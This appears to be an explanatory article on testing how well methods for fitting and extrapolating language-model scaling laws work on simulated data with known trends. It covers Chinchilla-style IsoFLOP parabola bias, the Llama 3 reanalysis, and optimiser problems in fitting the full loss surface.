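# Testing Extrapolations of AI Scaling Laws on Simulated Data with Known Trends

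## How a fitting method is tested on data with a known trend

A scaling law is a formula that relates a machine-learning model's performance to the resources used to train it. Developers train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend the curve to a much larger model they have not yet trained. If they later train the larger model, the result shows how far off the forecast was, but not why. Researchers therefore also test fitting methods on artificial data. They choose a curve, generate the results of simulated training runs from it, and check whether the method recovers the curve and extends it correctly beyond the data.

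### Scaling laws and the decisions that rest on them

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a text. Training adjusts the model's N parameters using D tokens of text. The compute budget, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes, about 6ND for the usual designs. Loss is the model's average prediction error on text held out of training. It is usually measured in nats, a logarithmic unit. A loss of 3.2 means that the model gives the actual next token an average probability (geometric mean) of about 4%, and a loss of 1.7 means about 18%.

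Loss tends to fall with scale along a power law. In the plainest form, L = ax^(-k), each tenfold increase in the resource x divides the loss by the same factor, and the loss heads for zero. Text is never fully predictable, however, so many formulas add a floor:

L(x) = E + A·x^(-α)

E is the irreducible loss, the level that loss approaches but does not go below. A sets the size of the loss above E, and the exponent α sets how fast that part shrinks. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, call this part the excess loss and show that halving it takes 2^(1/α) times the resource, or about 100 times when α = 0.15.

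Probably the most popular formula, in the judgement of Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, has separate terms for model size and data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues introduced it in 2022 with the Chinchilla models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

This loss surface also determines the best way to divide a compute budget between model size and training tokens. Because D = C/(6N), a larger model must train on fewer tokens when C is fixed. Loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β, where slightly increasing the model size would lower the A term as much as the loss of tokens would raise the B term. The best model size therefore grows as C^a and the best token count as C^b, with allocation exponents a = β/(α+β) and b = α/(α+β). If α and β are equal, both exponents are 0.5, so with 100 times the compute, the best model is 10 times larger and trains on 10 times as many tokens.

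Two methods of estimating these exponents are known by their names in the Chinchilla paper, Approach 2 and Approach 3. Approach 2 groups the runs by compute, plots loss against model size within each group (an IsoFLOP curve), fits a parabola to each curve, and fits a power law through the minima. Approach 3 fits all five unknowns of the loss surface at once.

Benchmark scores need a different shape, because no score can exceed 100%. A common choice is the logistic, an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, write the expected score as γ + (1−γ)/(1+e^(−η)). Here γ is the score from guessing, which is 0.25 on a test with four options per question, and η measures the model's ability, which depends on its size, training tokens and model family. They fitted this curve to hundreds of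 models from a public leaderboard, so a forecast may use data from other developers' finished models as well as a laboratory's own small runs.

Laboratories extrapolate because they cannot afford to experiment at full size. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 papers, describes scaling laws as a guide to choosing model size, dataset size, architecture and training settings. Different procedures have led to different recommendations. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the dataset should grow more slowly than the model, in proportion to N^0.74, where N is model size. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow at roughly the same rate. Smaller disagreements can also be expensive. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that relying on Approach 2 instead of Approach 3 would have wasted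 6.5% of the training budget for Meta's Llama 3 405B, or about $1.4 million.

The forecasts also extend far beyond the data. Most of the surveyed papers trained only models below one billion parameters, and most of those that reported how many data points they used had fewer than 50. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a scaling law stays accurate beyond its data.

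### The steps of a recovery test

Statisticians have long tested their methods on simulated data. In *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, Morris, White and Crowther (2019) explain that the main advantage is knowing the truth from which the data were generated. A recovery test applies this idea to scaling laws. The settings below come from simulations by Czech and colleagues.

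1. Choose a true curve. Their simplest is L = 1.69 + 400/N^0.31 + 400/D^0.31, for which a and b are both exactly 0.5.
2. Choose the scales of the simulated runs. They used five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP, with 15 model sizes at each, and computed the true loss for all 75 combinations.
3. Add noise. Real losses scatter around any smooth curve, so the experimenter adds a random number to each simulated loss. Where the aim was realism, the standard deviation was between 0.01 and 0.05, to match the scatter in real experiments.
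4. Fit. The method under test receives the noisy losses and returns an estimated curve or its exponents.
5. Extrapolate. Several of their tests extend the fit to 10^24 FLOP, a thousand times the largest simulated budget.
6. Compare the estimates and the forecast with the true values.
7. Repeat with fresh noise. In their largest comparison they drew 256 sets of noise for each combination of settings, which came to 9,216 fits per method.

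The first two steps require the most judgement. Morris and colleagues distinguish simulations that show a method working in a plausible setting from simulations that make conditions harder until it fails, and they consider both useful. They also warn against confusing what the experimenter knows with what an analyst could know. This mistake is easy to make in scaling-law tests, because an experimenter who knows the true curve can centre the simulated model sizes exactly on the best one, whereas a laboratory has to guess the best size.

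Repetition matters because a method can get a good answer from a single noisy dataset by luck. Even with many repetitions, a method's measured performance is an estimate. If a method's intervals contain the right answer 95% of the time, the rate measured over 256 repetitions has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a measured rate of 93% could easily be due to chance. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology*, a later guide built on the same planning steps, includes formulas for the number of repetitions needed for a desired precision.

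A noise-free test doesn't need repeating, because the simulated losses lie exactly on the true curve. The method fits the same formula that generated the losses, and the runs are numerous and varied enough to determine every unknown, so a sound method must return the true values, up to rounding. Approach 2 does so on the symmetric surface in step 1. Any larger error comes from the procedure itself, either because the method relies on an approximation that does not hold or because its optimiser (the search routine that looks for the best-fitting values) has stopped in the wrong place. Czech and colleagues call the bias they found in Approach 2 on less symmetric surfaces "structural, not statistical". A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, since two methods that both recover a noise-free curve may differ greatly in how much a little noise affects their results.

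### Measures of error

Bias is the mean of the estimates across the repeated simulations minus the true value. Variance measures the spread of the estimates around their mean. The average squared error equals the variance plus the square of the bias, so a method with a small bias and little spread can outperform an unbiased method whose estimates vary widely. The spread usually comes from noise in the losses, but the optimiser can add to it. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) isolates the optimiser's contribution by fitting the same data 30 times from different random starting points.

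Czech and colleagues report the worst-case error, the largest in all the simulations, alongside the typical one, because a laboratory usually runs a scaling study once and an average can hide rare large errors. The two measures can rank methods differently. One version of Approach 3 was slightly more accurate than another in the typical case but much less accurate in the worst case. The largest error also tends to grow with the number of simulations, so comparing worst-case errors is fair only between methods tested on the same number.

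For a method that reports an interval, coverage is the share of simulations in which the interval contains the true value. Coverage of a 95% interval should be close to 95%, and lower coverage means that the method is overconfident. If the method is biased, adding runs narrows the interval around the wrong value, so coverage falls as the data improve. Coverage is informative only alongside the interval's width, because an interval from zero to infinity would always contain the true value. Researchers can also measure coverage on real data once the outcomes are known. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tested two versions of a neural network that forecasts benchmark accuracy. Their intervals were meant to contain 80% of the true accuracies but contained 74.6% and 77.6%.

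All of these measures can apply to a parameter of the curve or to a forecast made from it. Statisticians mostly study parameters. In a sample of 100 simulation studies from one medical-statistics journal, Morris and colleagues found 64 about estimating a quantity and only three about predictive performance. They note that the best method for one purpose may not be the best for the other. Developers care about the forecast when they want to know what a larger model will achieve, and about the allocation exponents and the constants in front of them when they want to divide a budget.

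The measures can differ widely for the same fit. Suppose that the true curve is L = 1.7 + 1.5x^(-0.15), where x is compute in units of the smallest run, and that a fit estimates every parameter correctly except the exponent, which it puts at 0.14, an error of 7%. At x = 1,000,000 the predicted loss is 1.92 instead of 1.89, an error of 1.5%. But a developer who used the fit to budget for a loss of 1.89 would set aside 2.7 times the compute needed, because the curve is so flat at this scale that a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. The gap also widens with the distance extrapolated. Zhao and Ren show that uncertainty about the exponent contributes to uncertainty in the forecast in proportion to the logarithm of that distance, and that having to estimate the floor adds more.

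A close fit to the observed runs does not guarantee a good forecast. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) reports that the parameter values that best fit a learning curve do not generally extrapolate best, and argues for judging scaling laws by their error on the extrapolated part of the curve.

### A worked example: the missing floor

The same true curve, L = 1.7 + 1.5x^(-0.15), shows how a curve that fits the data well can still give a bad forecast. Suppose a researcher observes two runs without noise, with losses of 3.20 at x = 1 and 2.45 at x = 100. The researcher leaves out the floor of 1.7 and fits a plain power law through the two points, which gives L = 3.20x^(-0.058).

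| Compute (x) | True loss | Power law without a floor | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.76 | 2.80 | +1.4% |
| 100 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2.08 | 1.88 | −9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.89 | 1.44 | −24% |

The curve appears to fit very well within the observed range. A third run at x = 10 would differ from it by 0.04, which is within the range of noise that Czech and colleagues took from real experiments, so the researcher could easily dismiss the gap as noise. At x = 1,000,000, however, the curve predicts a loss of 1.44, well below the floor of 1.7 that no amount of compute can beat. The true loss at that point is 1.89, which the fitted curve reaches at about x = 9,100, so the researcher would underestimate the compute needed for that loss by a factor of 110.

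Leaving out the floor is a realistic mistake, since the formula that Kaplan and colleagues used in 2020 has no irreducible term. The omission also distorts the exponent, which comes out at 0.058 instead of 0.15, because a power law without a floor can approximate a flattening curve only by being shallow from the start. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns of this link between floor and exponent and recommends looking at the residuals, the gaps between observed and fitted losses. Here the fitted curve lies above the true one everywhere between the two observed runs and below it everywhere beyond them. With enough runs in between, the residuals would all have the same sign, which noise alone would rarely produce.

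Restoring the floor solves the problem only if the data can determine its value. Exact losses at x = 1, 10 and 100 are enough to do this. The loss drops by 0.438 over the first factor of ten and by 0.310 over the second, and the ratio of the two drops equals 10^α. This gives α = 0.15, and then A = 1.5 and E = 1.7, which are the true values. If noise raises the middle loss by 0.02, the same algebra gives an exponent of 0.10, a floor of 1.21 and a forecast of 1.69 at x = 1,000,000. If noise lowers it by 0.02 instead, the exponent becomes 0.20, the floor 1.95 and the forecast 2.03. Both wrong curves pass exactly through their three points, so the quality of the fit doesn't reveal the error. Real studies have more runs, which reduces the sensitivity to noise by an amount that depends on where the runs lie.

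Researchers have offered three explanations for errors of this kind. The first is that the fitting procedure returns the wrong curve even when the data determine the right one, as Czech and colleagues argue of Approach 2. The second is that the runs are too few, too noisy or too alike to single out one curve. Mlodozeniec and Frei give an example in which two almost equally good fits imply compute needs that differ by a factor of 74.6. The third is that real losses or scores follow a curve of a different form, with a floor or a change of slope that the fitted formula lacks. A single forecast can suffer from all three problems. Czech and colleagues, for instance, list as a limitation that their study assumes the Chinchilla formula is correct. Researchers disagree about which source of error dominates in practice. The answer affects what a laboratory should work on, because a better optimiser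 cannot correct a formula that lacks a floor, and a better formula helps little if the runs cannot determine its parameters.

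## Bias from fitting parabolas to runs of equal compute

Approach 2 can return the wrong curve even from perfect data, which makes it the clearest example of a forecast that fails because of the fitting method. It is also one of the most popular methods, and Czech and colleagues list scaling studies from DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon that used it. It is appealing because every step is an ordinary polynomial or straight-line fit, which a computer can solve without an optimiser. However, adding more runs does not remove the method's error, whose size can be found with a short calculation.

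### The three steps and a case where they work

The laboratory trains models of several sizes N at each of several compute budgets C. It then fits a parabola, L = p(ln N)² + q ln N + r, to the losses L at each budget. The parabola's lowest point, at ln N = −q/(2p), gives the estimated best model size N* for that budget, and C/(6N*) gives the estimated best token count D*.

In the last step, the laboratory plots the logarithm of D* against the logarithm of C and fits a straight line. The slope is the allocation exponent b, and the intercept sets the constant in front of the power law. The laboratory extends the line to get the recommended number of tokens for a much larger run, so the slope and intercept both have to be right.

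Czech and colleagues first tried the method on noise-free runs from the previous section's symmetric surface, where α and β are both 0.31. Approach 2 recovered the exponent and the intercept almost to the limit of the computer's precision. The line, extended to 10^24 FLOP, gave the correct 408.2 billion tokens.

They then changed only the loss surface, using the exponents published for Chinchilla, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The method still recovered the allocation exponent but underestimated the optimal number of tokens at every compute budget. They call this result counterintuitive, since the data were exact and the runs were ideally placed.

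### Why the parabola misses the minimum

The error comes from the shape of the IsoFLOP curve. Let u = ln(N/N*), so that u = 0 at the true best size. With compute fixed, a model that is larger by some factor trains on fewer tokens by the same factor, and the loss along the curve is

L(u) = E + P·e^(−αu) + Q·e^(βu)

Here P and Q are the values of the two terms A/N^α and B/D^β at the optimum. The slope is zero at the minimum, so αP = βQ. Call this shared value K. Differentiating again gives the curvature and the lopsidedness of the curve at its minimum:

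- second derivative: α²P + β²Q = K(α+β)
- third derivative: β³Q − α³P = K(β²−α²)

The ratio of the third derivative to the second is β−α. If α = β, the curve is symmetric about its minimum, and a parabola fitted to evenly placed runs has its vertex there. If α is larger than β, the loss rises faster on the side of the smaller models. Because a parabola is symmetric, the best fit then has its vertex shifted towards larger models and fewer tokens.

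The size of the shift depends on the width of the grid, meaning the range of model sizes at each budget. Suppose that the runs extend from −h to h in u. Near the minimum, the loss above its lowest value is approximately

½K(α+β)u² + ⅙K(β²−α²)u³

A least-squares parabola has no cubic term, so it replaces u³ with the straight line that best imitates it over the grid. The slope of that line is the average of u⁴ divided by the average of u², which is 0.682h² for 15 evenly spaced points. The vertex of the resulting parabola lies at

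u ≈ 0.114(α−β)h²

K cancels, so the formula doesn't depend on the compute budget or the constants E, A and B. The formula also shows that extra runs help little, since 0.114 falls only to 0.100 with a very large number of points on the same grid.

Czech and colleagues' widest grid covers sizes from one sixteenth to 16 times the optimum (±16×), so h = ln 16 = 2.77. On the Chinchilla surface, the formula gives a shift of 0.114 × 0.06 × 7.69 = 0.052 in ln N, or 5.1% too few tokens. Their simulation also gave 5.1%, with the fitted line predicting 3.83 trillion tokens at 10^24 FLOP against a true optimum of 4.04 trillion. On the narrowest grid, ±2×, both the formula and the simulation give 0.3%.

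Their more extreme surface has α = 0.465 and β = 0.155, a ratio of three. On it, the simulated shortfall at 10^24 FLOP grew from 1.7% on the narrowest grid to 23% on the widest. The formula gives 1.7% and 24%. It slightly overestimates the error when the grid is wide and the curve is very lopsided because it omits the higher derivatives. Czech and colleagues say that typical experiments use grids between ±4× and ±8×. In that range, the shortfall was 1.3% to 2.9% on the Chinchilla surface and 6.5% to 14% on the asymmetric one.

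Such strong asymmetry is rare. Of the 30 published estimates that Czech and colleagues collected, only three have one exponent more than twice as large as the other. But most of the 30 come from Approach 2, so they may carry some of its errors.

The paper also gives a figure of 4.1% for the widest grid on the Chinchilla surface. This is the relative change in the intercept of the logarithmic line, from −0.555 to −0.578, and could easily be mistaken for the error in tokens. The intercept is a base-10 logarithm, so lowering it by 0.023 multiplies every token estimate by 0.949, which is the same 5.1% shortfall. The percentage change in a logarithm depends on the units. Counting tokens in billions would make the true intercept −9.555, and the same mistake would be an error of 0.24%. On the asymmetric surface, the intercept changes by 8.5% while the token estimate falls by 23%.

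### Grids that miss the optimum

Real laboratories have to guess the optimum, so Czech and colleagues also centred each grid at three times the optimal token count. On the symmetric surface, where the parabola had worked perfectly, the method now overestimated the best token count by 4.0% on the narrowest grid and 1.5% on the widest. A wide grid reduces the error because it still includes many runs on both sides of the minimum.

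The exponent was still exactly right. In the formula for L(u), the loss above the minimum is K multiplied by a function of only u, α and β. The IsoFLOP curves at different budgets are therefore copies of a single curve, stretched vertically by different amounts. Stretching a curve vertically does not move the vertex of the parabola fitted to it. If the grid sits in the same place relative to the optimum at every budget, the vertex misses the optimum by the same factor at each one. This adds the same constant to every logarithm, which raises or lowers the final line without changing its slope.

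The fitted line gets the wrong slope if the grid drifts away from the optimum as compute grows. Czech and colleagues simulated a grid that was centered on the optimum at the smallest budget and moved steadily to three times the optimal token count at the largest. The parabola's vertex was then nearly right at small budgets and too high at large ones, so the line was too steep. On the symmetric surface with the narrowest grid, the exponent was about 0.504 instead of 0.500. This made the token count 6.1% too high at 10^24 FLOP, and the error grows by about one percentage point with every further factor of ten in compute, whereas an error in the intercept alone would stay the same size.

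*Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), a study of models whose units communicate in discrete pulses, used both parabolas and Approach 3 to estimate the exponent for model size from real runs. The parabolas gave 0.748 and Approach 3 gave 0.745. This agreement is evidence against a serious drift in that experiment, but it is not much evidence that the intercept is right. An exponent near 0.75 implies that β is about three times α, and on such a surface centred parabolas would give the right exponent but the wrong number of tokens.

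In a real experiment, lopsided curves and misplaced grids occur together. The table gives the errors in the recommended token count at 10^24 FLOP, taken from a companion web article by Czech and colleagues. A minus sign means too few tokens.

| Surface | Grid width | Centred on the optimum | Centred at 3× the optimum | Drifting to 3× the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | ±2× | −0.3% | +7.1% | +11.6% |
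| Chinchilla | ±4× | −1.3% | +5.7% | +9.8% |
| Chinchilla | ±8× | −2.9% | +3.4% | +6.9% |
| Chinchilla | ±16× | −5.1% | +0.2% | +3.1% |
| Asymmetric | ±2× | −1.7% | +19.2% | +34.6% |
| Asymmetric | ±4× | −6.5% | +14.4% | +30.0% |
| Asymmetric | ±8× | −13.9% | +7.0% | +23.0% |
| Asymmetric | ±16× | −23.1% | −2.4% | +14.0% |

On the Chinchilla surface, the errors from a 3× offset and a ±16× grid almost cancel, leaving an error of 0.2%. Czech and colleagues call this a coincidence. A laboratory could not arrange the cancellation without knowing the optimum and both exponents.

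The largest error, 35%, occurs on the narrowest grid, where the parabola should be most accurate. Adding up separate errors does not explain it: the same drift costs only 6.1% on the symmetric surface, and the asymmetric surface costs −1.7% when the grid is centred. The explanation is that lopsidedness makes a misplaced grid much more harmful. If c is the distance from the optimum to the centre of the grid in ln D, repeating the expansion gives an error in ln D* of about

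(α−β)(c²/2 − 0.114h²)

plus a further term that remains even when α = β. For an offset of 3×, c is 1.10. On the narrowest grid of the asymmetric surface, the c² part alone adds 0.19 to ln D*, or about 20% more tokens. With a drifting grid this error is largest at the largest budgets, where it steepens the line before a thousandfold extrapolation. A wider grid strengthens the negative part of the formula, which is why the errors in the last two columns fall as the grid widens.

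On the symmetric surface, a grid centred 200% above the optimum still led to an estimate only 4% too high. Without noise, a second set of runs centred on that estimate would remove nearly all of the remaining error. A laboratory can also group runs by budget without fitting a parabola. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), for example, divides its runs into 18 groups of similar compute and finds each minimum by fitting a formula for the IsoFLOP profile with nonlinear least squares.

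### From misallocated tokens to wasted compute

A developer who trains on the wrong number of tokens gets a worse model than the same compute could have produced. Czech and colleagues measure the harm by finding the smallest compute budget that could have reached the same loss if split optimally between model size and training tokens. The difference between the actual budget and this smaller one is the wasted compute, which they call deadweight compute loss, after the economists' term for value lost when a price is distorted.

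The shape of the IsoFLOP curve gives a simple approximation to this measure. If the token count is wrong by δ in its natural logarithm, the loss rises by about ½K(α+β)δ². At the optimum, a small proportional increase in compute lowers the loss at a rate of K. Dividing the first by the second gives

wasted share of the budget ≈ ½(α+β)δ²

Because δ is squared, small errors waste very little compute. The 5.1% shortfall on the Chinchilla surface wastes less than 0.1% of the budget. On the asymmetric surface, the 23% shortfall wastes about 2%, and even the 35% excess wastes less than 3%. Using 60% too many tokens on the Chinchilla surface would waste about 7%. A method that clearly fails to recover the true values may therefore still be accurate enough for a developer who only wants to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens.

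*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that IsoFLOP curves become flatter around the minimum as the budget grows, and concludes that the flagship model's performance is relatively robust to small changes in the split between size and tokens. On the Chinchilla formula this is true of the loss, because K shrinks as compute increases. But the benefit of extra compute shrinks in the same proportion, so the same percentage error in tokens wastes the same share of the budget at every scale, and therefore more money when the budget is larger.

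The parabola fits waste more compute when asymmetry, drift and a long extrapolation coincide. Czech and colleagues simulated runs from the published loss surfaces of two multimodal models, which handle images or audio as well as text. They used the narrowest grid with a drift to 3× and extended the fits to 3.8×10^25 FLOP, the budget of Meta's Llama 3 405B. The fits wasted 8.0% of that budget for an audio-text model whose exponents differ by a factor of about 1.6, and 10.1% for the other model, whose exponents differ by a factor of about 1.9.

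### The Llama 3 reanalysis

Meta's researchers used Approach 2 to choose the size of their largest Llama 3 model. They trained models of between 40 million and 16 billion parameters at budgets from 6×10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, fitted parabolas, and extrapolated the resulting power law to a budget 3,800 times larger. The predicted optimum was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and they trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens.

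Such an extrapolation is very sensitive to the exponent. Meta's text gives a rounded exponent of 0.53 and a rounded coefficient of 0.29, which yield only 10.5 trillion tokens at the target budget. With an exponent of 0.537, the value Czech and colleagues attribute to Meta, the same coefficient yields 15.8 trillion.

Czech and colleagues read the coordinates of Meta's runs off the published graph and repeated the fit. They got an exponent of 0.5368, which suggests that they reproduced Meta's procedure closely. They then fitted the same points with Approach 3. Approach 2 recommended about 60% more tokens than Approach 3, and a correspondingly smaller model. Judged by the Approach 3 surface, following Approach 2 would waste 6.5% of the budget, the $1.4 million mentioned in the previous section. They resampled the data to get a 90% interval for this waste of $412,000 to $2.9 million, or roughly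 2% to 14% of the budget.

The percentages are more reliable than the dollar figures. Czech and colleagues assume that an H100, the processor Meta used, costs $2 per hour and runs at 50% of its full speed. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 400 trillion operations per second was 41% of full speed, so full speed is close to 1,000 trillion. At half that speed, 6.5% of the budget would cost about $2.7 million. The published figure of $1.4 million corresponds to processors running at full speed. At the 400 trillion that Meta achieved, the cost would be about $3.4 million.

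The biases described above may account for only part of the 6.5%. Czech and colleagues generated artificial runs from a surface fitted to the Llama 3 data, whose two exponents are almost equal, and applied the narrowest grid and the drift to 3×. Approach 2 then wasted only 0.2% of the budget, which corresponds to a token error of about 8% instead of 60%. They conclude that the biases in Meta's actual runs must be much larger than the simulated ones. This is possible, because the grids in the published curves are visibly off-centre by amounts that vary with the budget. But the simulated runs followed the fitted formula exactly, so the gap could also come from noise, which affects Approach 2 more than Approach 3, or from a true loss surface of a different form.

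Czech and colleagues removed duplicate runs from the real data, then runs far out on the longer side of an off-centre grid and individual outliers. Next they removed whole budgets at which the parabola's upward curvature was not statistically distinguishable from zero. After filtering, Approach 2 agreed closely with the Approach 3 fit to the unfiltered data, and the estimated waste became negligible. Nearly all of the improvement came from removing the off-centre runs and the budgets with weak curvature.

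The disagreement therefore depends on a limited set of runs, and Approach 3 reached much the same answer with those runs included. This is good evidence that Approach 2 handled them badly, but weaker evidence about why. The off-centre filter targets the bias from misplaced grids, but noise can also push the vertex far in either direction when a budget has little measurable curvature.

The same filters helped less on the original Chinchilla runs. The estimated waste at 5.8×10^23 FLOP fell from 37.9% to 12.5%, which is still almost twice the unfiltered figure for Llama 3. The methods already disagreed somewhat in the Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), where Approach 3 favoured smaller models at large budgets than the other two approaches did, whereas for Llama 3 it favours a larger one.

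Unlike in the simulations, the "true" allocation for the real Llama 3 data comes from the Approach 3 surface, which was fitted to the same runs and extrapolated by the same factor of 3,800. The 6.5% is therefore the difference between two extrapolations. If the Chinchilla formula is wrong at that scale, Approach 2 could be closer to the best allocation, because a parabola on a narrow, well-centred grid can locate the minimum of any smooth curve without assuming its formula. Testing the two recommendations directly would require training models near Llama 3's compute budget with different splits between parameters and tokens.

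The runs also may not determine a single Approach 3 surface. Mlodozeniec and Frei examined four published sets of runs, including Llama 3's, and searched for surfaces that fitted at least as well as the one Approach 3 returned. At 300 times the largest observed compute, the surfaces they found gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Mlodozeniec and Frei held the ratio of tokens to parameters at 20, so these factors do not translate directly into errors of allocation. But the surface Czech and colleagues used to judge Meta's choice is one of many consistent with the data.

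## Fitting the whole loss surface: starting points, error models and failed searches

Approach 3 fits the loss surface itself, so it avoids the bias that comes from fitting parabolas. But no formula gives the best values of E, A, B, α and β together, so a computer has to search for them, and the search can stop at the wrong values. This happened in the Chinchilla paper, and other researchers relied on the faulty surface for two years before anyone published a correction.

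### The standard procedure

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* describes the version of Approach 3 that later studies treat as standard. It searches over the logarithms of E, A and B, and predicts the logarithm of the loss:

ln L(N, D) = ln(e^(ln E) + e^(ln A − α ln N) + e^(ln B − β ln D))

This is the usual loss surface rewritten as the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, or "log-sum-exp". A stays positive whatever value the search tries for ln A. The computer can also subtract the largest of the three exponents before adding the terms and add it back afterwards, which keeps the numbers within the range it can store.

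For each run, the residual z is the predicted log loss minus the observed log loss, so z = 0.01 means that the prediction is about 1% too high. The Huber loss turns each residual into a penalty:

- ½z² if |z| is at most δ
- δ(|z| − δ/2) if |z| is larger

The search minimises the total penalty. If each penalty were the squared residual, a failed run with ten times the usual residual would count a hundred times as much as a normal run. Under the Huber loss, it counts only about ten times as much.

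The Chinchilla team set δ to 0.001. Larger values made the fit follow the small runs too closely and predict larger held-out runs poorly. Smaller values made no difference because of the scatter in real losses. A scatter of 0.01 to 0.05 nats is at least 0.3% of a loss of 3, so most residuals already exceed δ, and the total penalty behaves much like a sum of absolute errors. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) tried values of δ from 0.01 to 0.000001 and also chose 0.001. But it compared them by how closely the curve fitted the observed runs, which does not show which value extrapolates best.

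The optimiser, L-BFGS, starts from a guess and moves downhill, using changes in the slope to estimate the curvature. It stops when its progress falls below a preset threshold. Because it can settle in a shallow valley near its starting point, the Chinchilla paper ran it from 4,500 starting points (five values each for α, β and ln E, and six each for ln A and ln B) and kept the best result.

Even thousands of starts don't guarantee the best fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei ran the standard search from 3,125 starting points on each of their four sets of runs. They also ran a slower search that can prove how low the total penalty can go. The standard fits had penalties 2% to 180% above that minimum.

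### Why the search is hard, and how to shorten it

Czech and colleagues measured the difficulty on noise-free runs from their asymmetric surface, where α is three times β. They calculated how sharply the squared error curves upwards in each direction from its minimum. The ratio of the greatest curvature to the smallest, called the condition number, was about 3.5×10^11. The error rises steeply when the exponents change but hardly at all when A or B changes. Once the exponents are nearly right, the error almost stops falling, so an optimiser can stop before A and B have converged.

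Part of this imbalance comes from the parameters' different scales. A is about 400 on this surface and the exponents are below 1, so a step of 0.01 is negligible for A but large for α. Searching over ln A instead of A multiplies the curvature in that direction by A², or about 160,000, which is one reason the log-sum-exp form helps.

The unknowns can also compensate for one another, so a large difference in one may barely show in the observed losses. One published fit to the Chinchilla runs has E = 1.69, B = 411 and β = 0.285, and another has E = 1.82, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. Although B is about five times larger in the second fit, E + B/D^β at 10 billion training tokens comes to 2.275 for the first and 2.276 for the second. At 100 billion tokens the two still differ by only 0.02.

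Variable projection, an established technique that Czech and colleagues adapted to the loss surface, removes three unknowns from the search. Once α and β are fixed, the predicted loss is a weighted sum of known quantities, E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β), and ordinary linear regression gives the best E, A and B directly. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Lay a grid over the two exponents, for example 32 values of α by 32 values of β.
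2. For each pair, calculate N^(−α) and D^(−β) for every run.
3. Solve for E, A and B by linear least squares, and record the sum of squared errors.
4. Start a local search from the pair with the smallest sum, repeating steps 2 and 3 for every new pair it tries.
5. Return the final exponents with the E, A and B that belong to them.

In the simulated case, the condition number of the two-exponent search was about 11. The grid is also much finer for the same effort, because 1,024 starting points allow 32 values for each of two unknowns but only four for each of five. Ordinary least squares in step 3 gives an exact formula for the slope, which speeds up the search, but it can return negative coefficients. Non-negative least squares prevents this, and Czech and colleagues paired it with a local search that doesn't use slopes.

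The first comparison of the searches used noise-free data, with three surfaces and 20 grid widths. The locally refined versions of variable projection recovered every parameter to within about 0.0000001%. The five-parameter search had errors of around 0.00001% when it used exact slopes and 0.001% when it estimated them numerically. All these errors are negligible in practice. A high condition number therefore need not ruin a fit if the data are exact and the search starts from a grid.

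### Five methods on noisy runs

Czech and colleagues deliberately made the noisy test hard. They used the asymmetric surface and a ±8× grid that drifted to three times the optimal token count. They added noise with standard deviations of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, only the lowest of which is within the range they found in real experiments. The designs had two to four compute budgets with 4 to 32 runs at each, so the smallest design had eight runs to estimate five unknowns. They ran each method on 9,216 simulated datasets.

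The table gives the largest error in the allocation exponent a, whose true value was 0.25.

| Method | Largest error, relative to 0.25 | Largest error, absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Approach 2 | 716% | 1.79 |
| Five-parameter search from one random start | 296% | 0.74 |
| Plain least squares from a grid of starts | 74% | 0.19 |
| Standard Approach 3 (log-sum-exp, log residuals, grid) | 44% | 0.11 |
| Variable projection | 34% | 0.09 |

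The percentage errors look worse for a than for b because a is the smaller exponent. Approach 2's worst error on b was 239%, which is the same absolute error of 1.79 divided by b's true value of 0.75.

An error of 1.79 would put a at about 2.0 or −1.5. A laboratory would reject either value, because it would mean that the best token count or the best model size shrinks as compute grows. An error of 0.11 is harder to spot because the exponent still looks plausible, but it changes the recommended model size by a factor of about two over a thousandfold extrapolation in compute.

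Random starting points caused a different kind of failure. The 296% error corresponds to an exponent of 0.99, close to the upper limit of 1 when α and β are both positive. An exponent this high requires a fitted α of almost zero, so model size has practically no effect on the predicted loss. Approach 3 therefore needs the grid of starting points.

Plain least squares and variable projection minimise the same sum of squared errors, so they should find the same answer except where they treat negative coefficients differently. The gap between 74% and 34% therefore comes mainly from the search. Czech and colleagues attribute it to the missing log-sum-exp form. The gap between 44% and 34% is harder to interpret because standard Approach 3 also minimises a different error. Each figure comes from a single worst dataset, and the typical accuracy of the two methods was similar. The test also left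 out the Huber loss. Its "standard" Approach 3 used squared log residuals instead, so the results do not show how well the complete Chinchilla procedure copes with failed runs.

A second test removed the difficulties, using a symmetric surface, grids centred on the optimum, and noise between 0.01 and 0.05. Approach 2 has no bias under these conditions, but the variance of its exponent estimate was still about eight times that of Approach 3 or variable projection, so it would need roughly eight times as many runs to be equally precise. Researchers often choose Approach 2 because they believe it makes better use of limited data, and this result contradicts that belief. The variance is probably higher because each parabola uses only the runs at its own budget. A study with five budgets therefore estimates 17 numbers (three for each parabola and two for the final line), whereas Approach 3 uses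 all the runs to estimate five.

### The error in the Chinchilla fit

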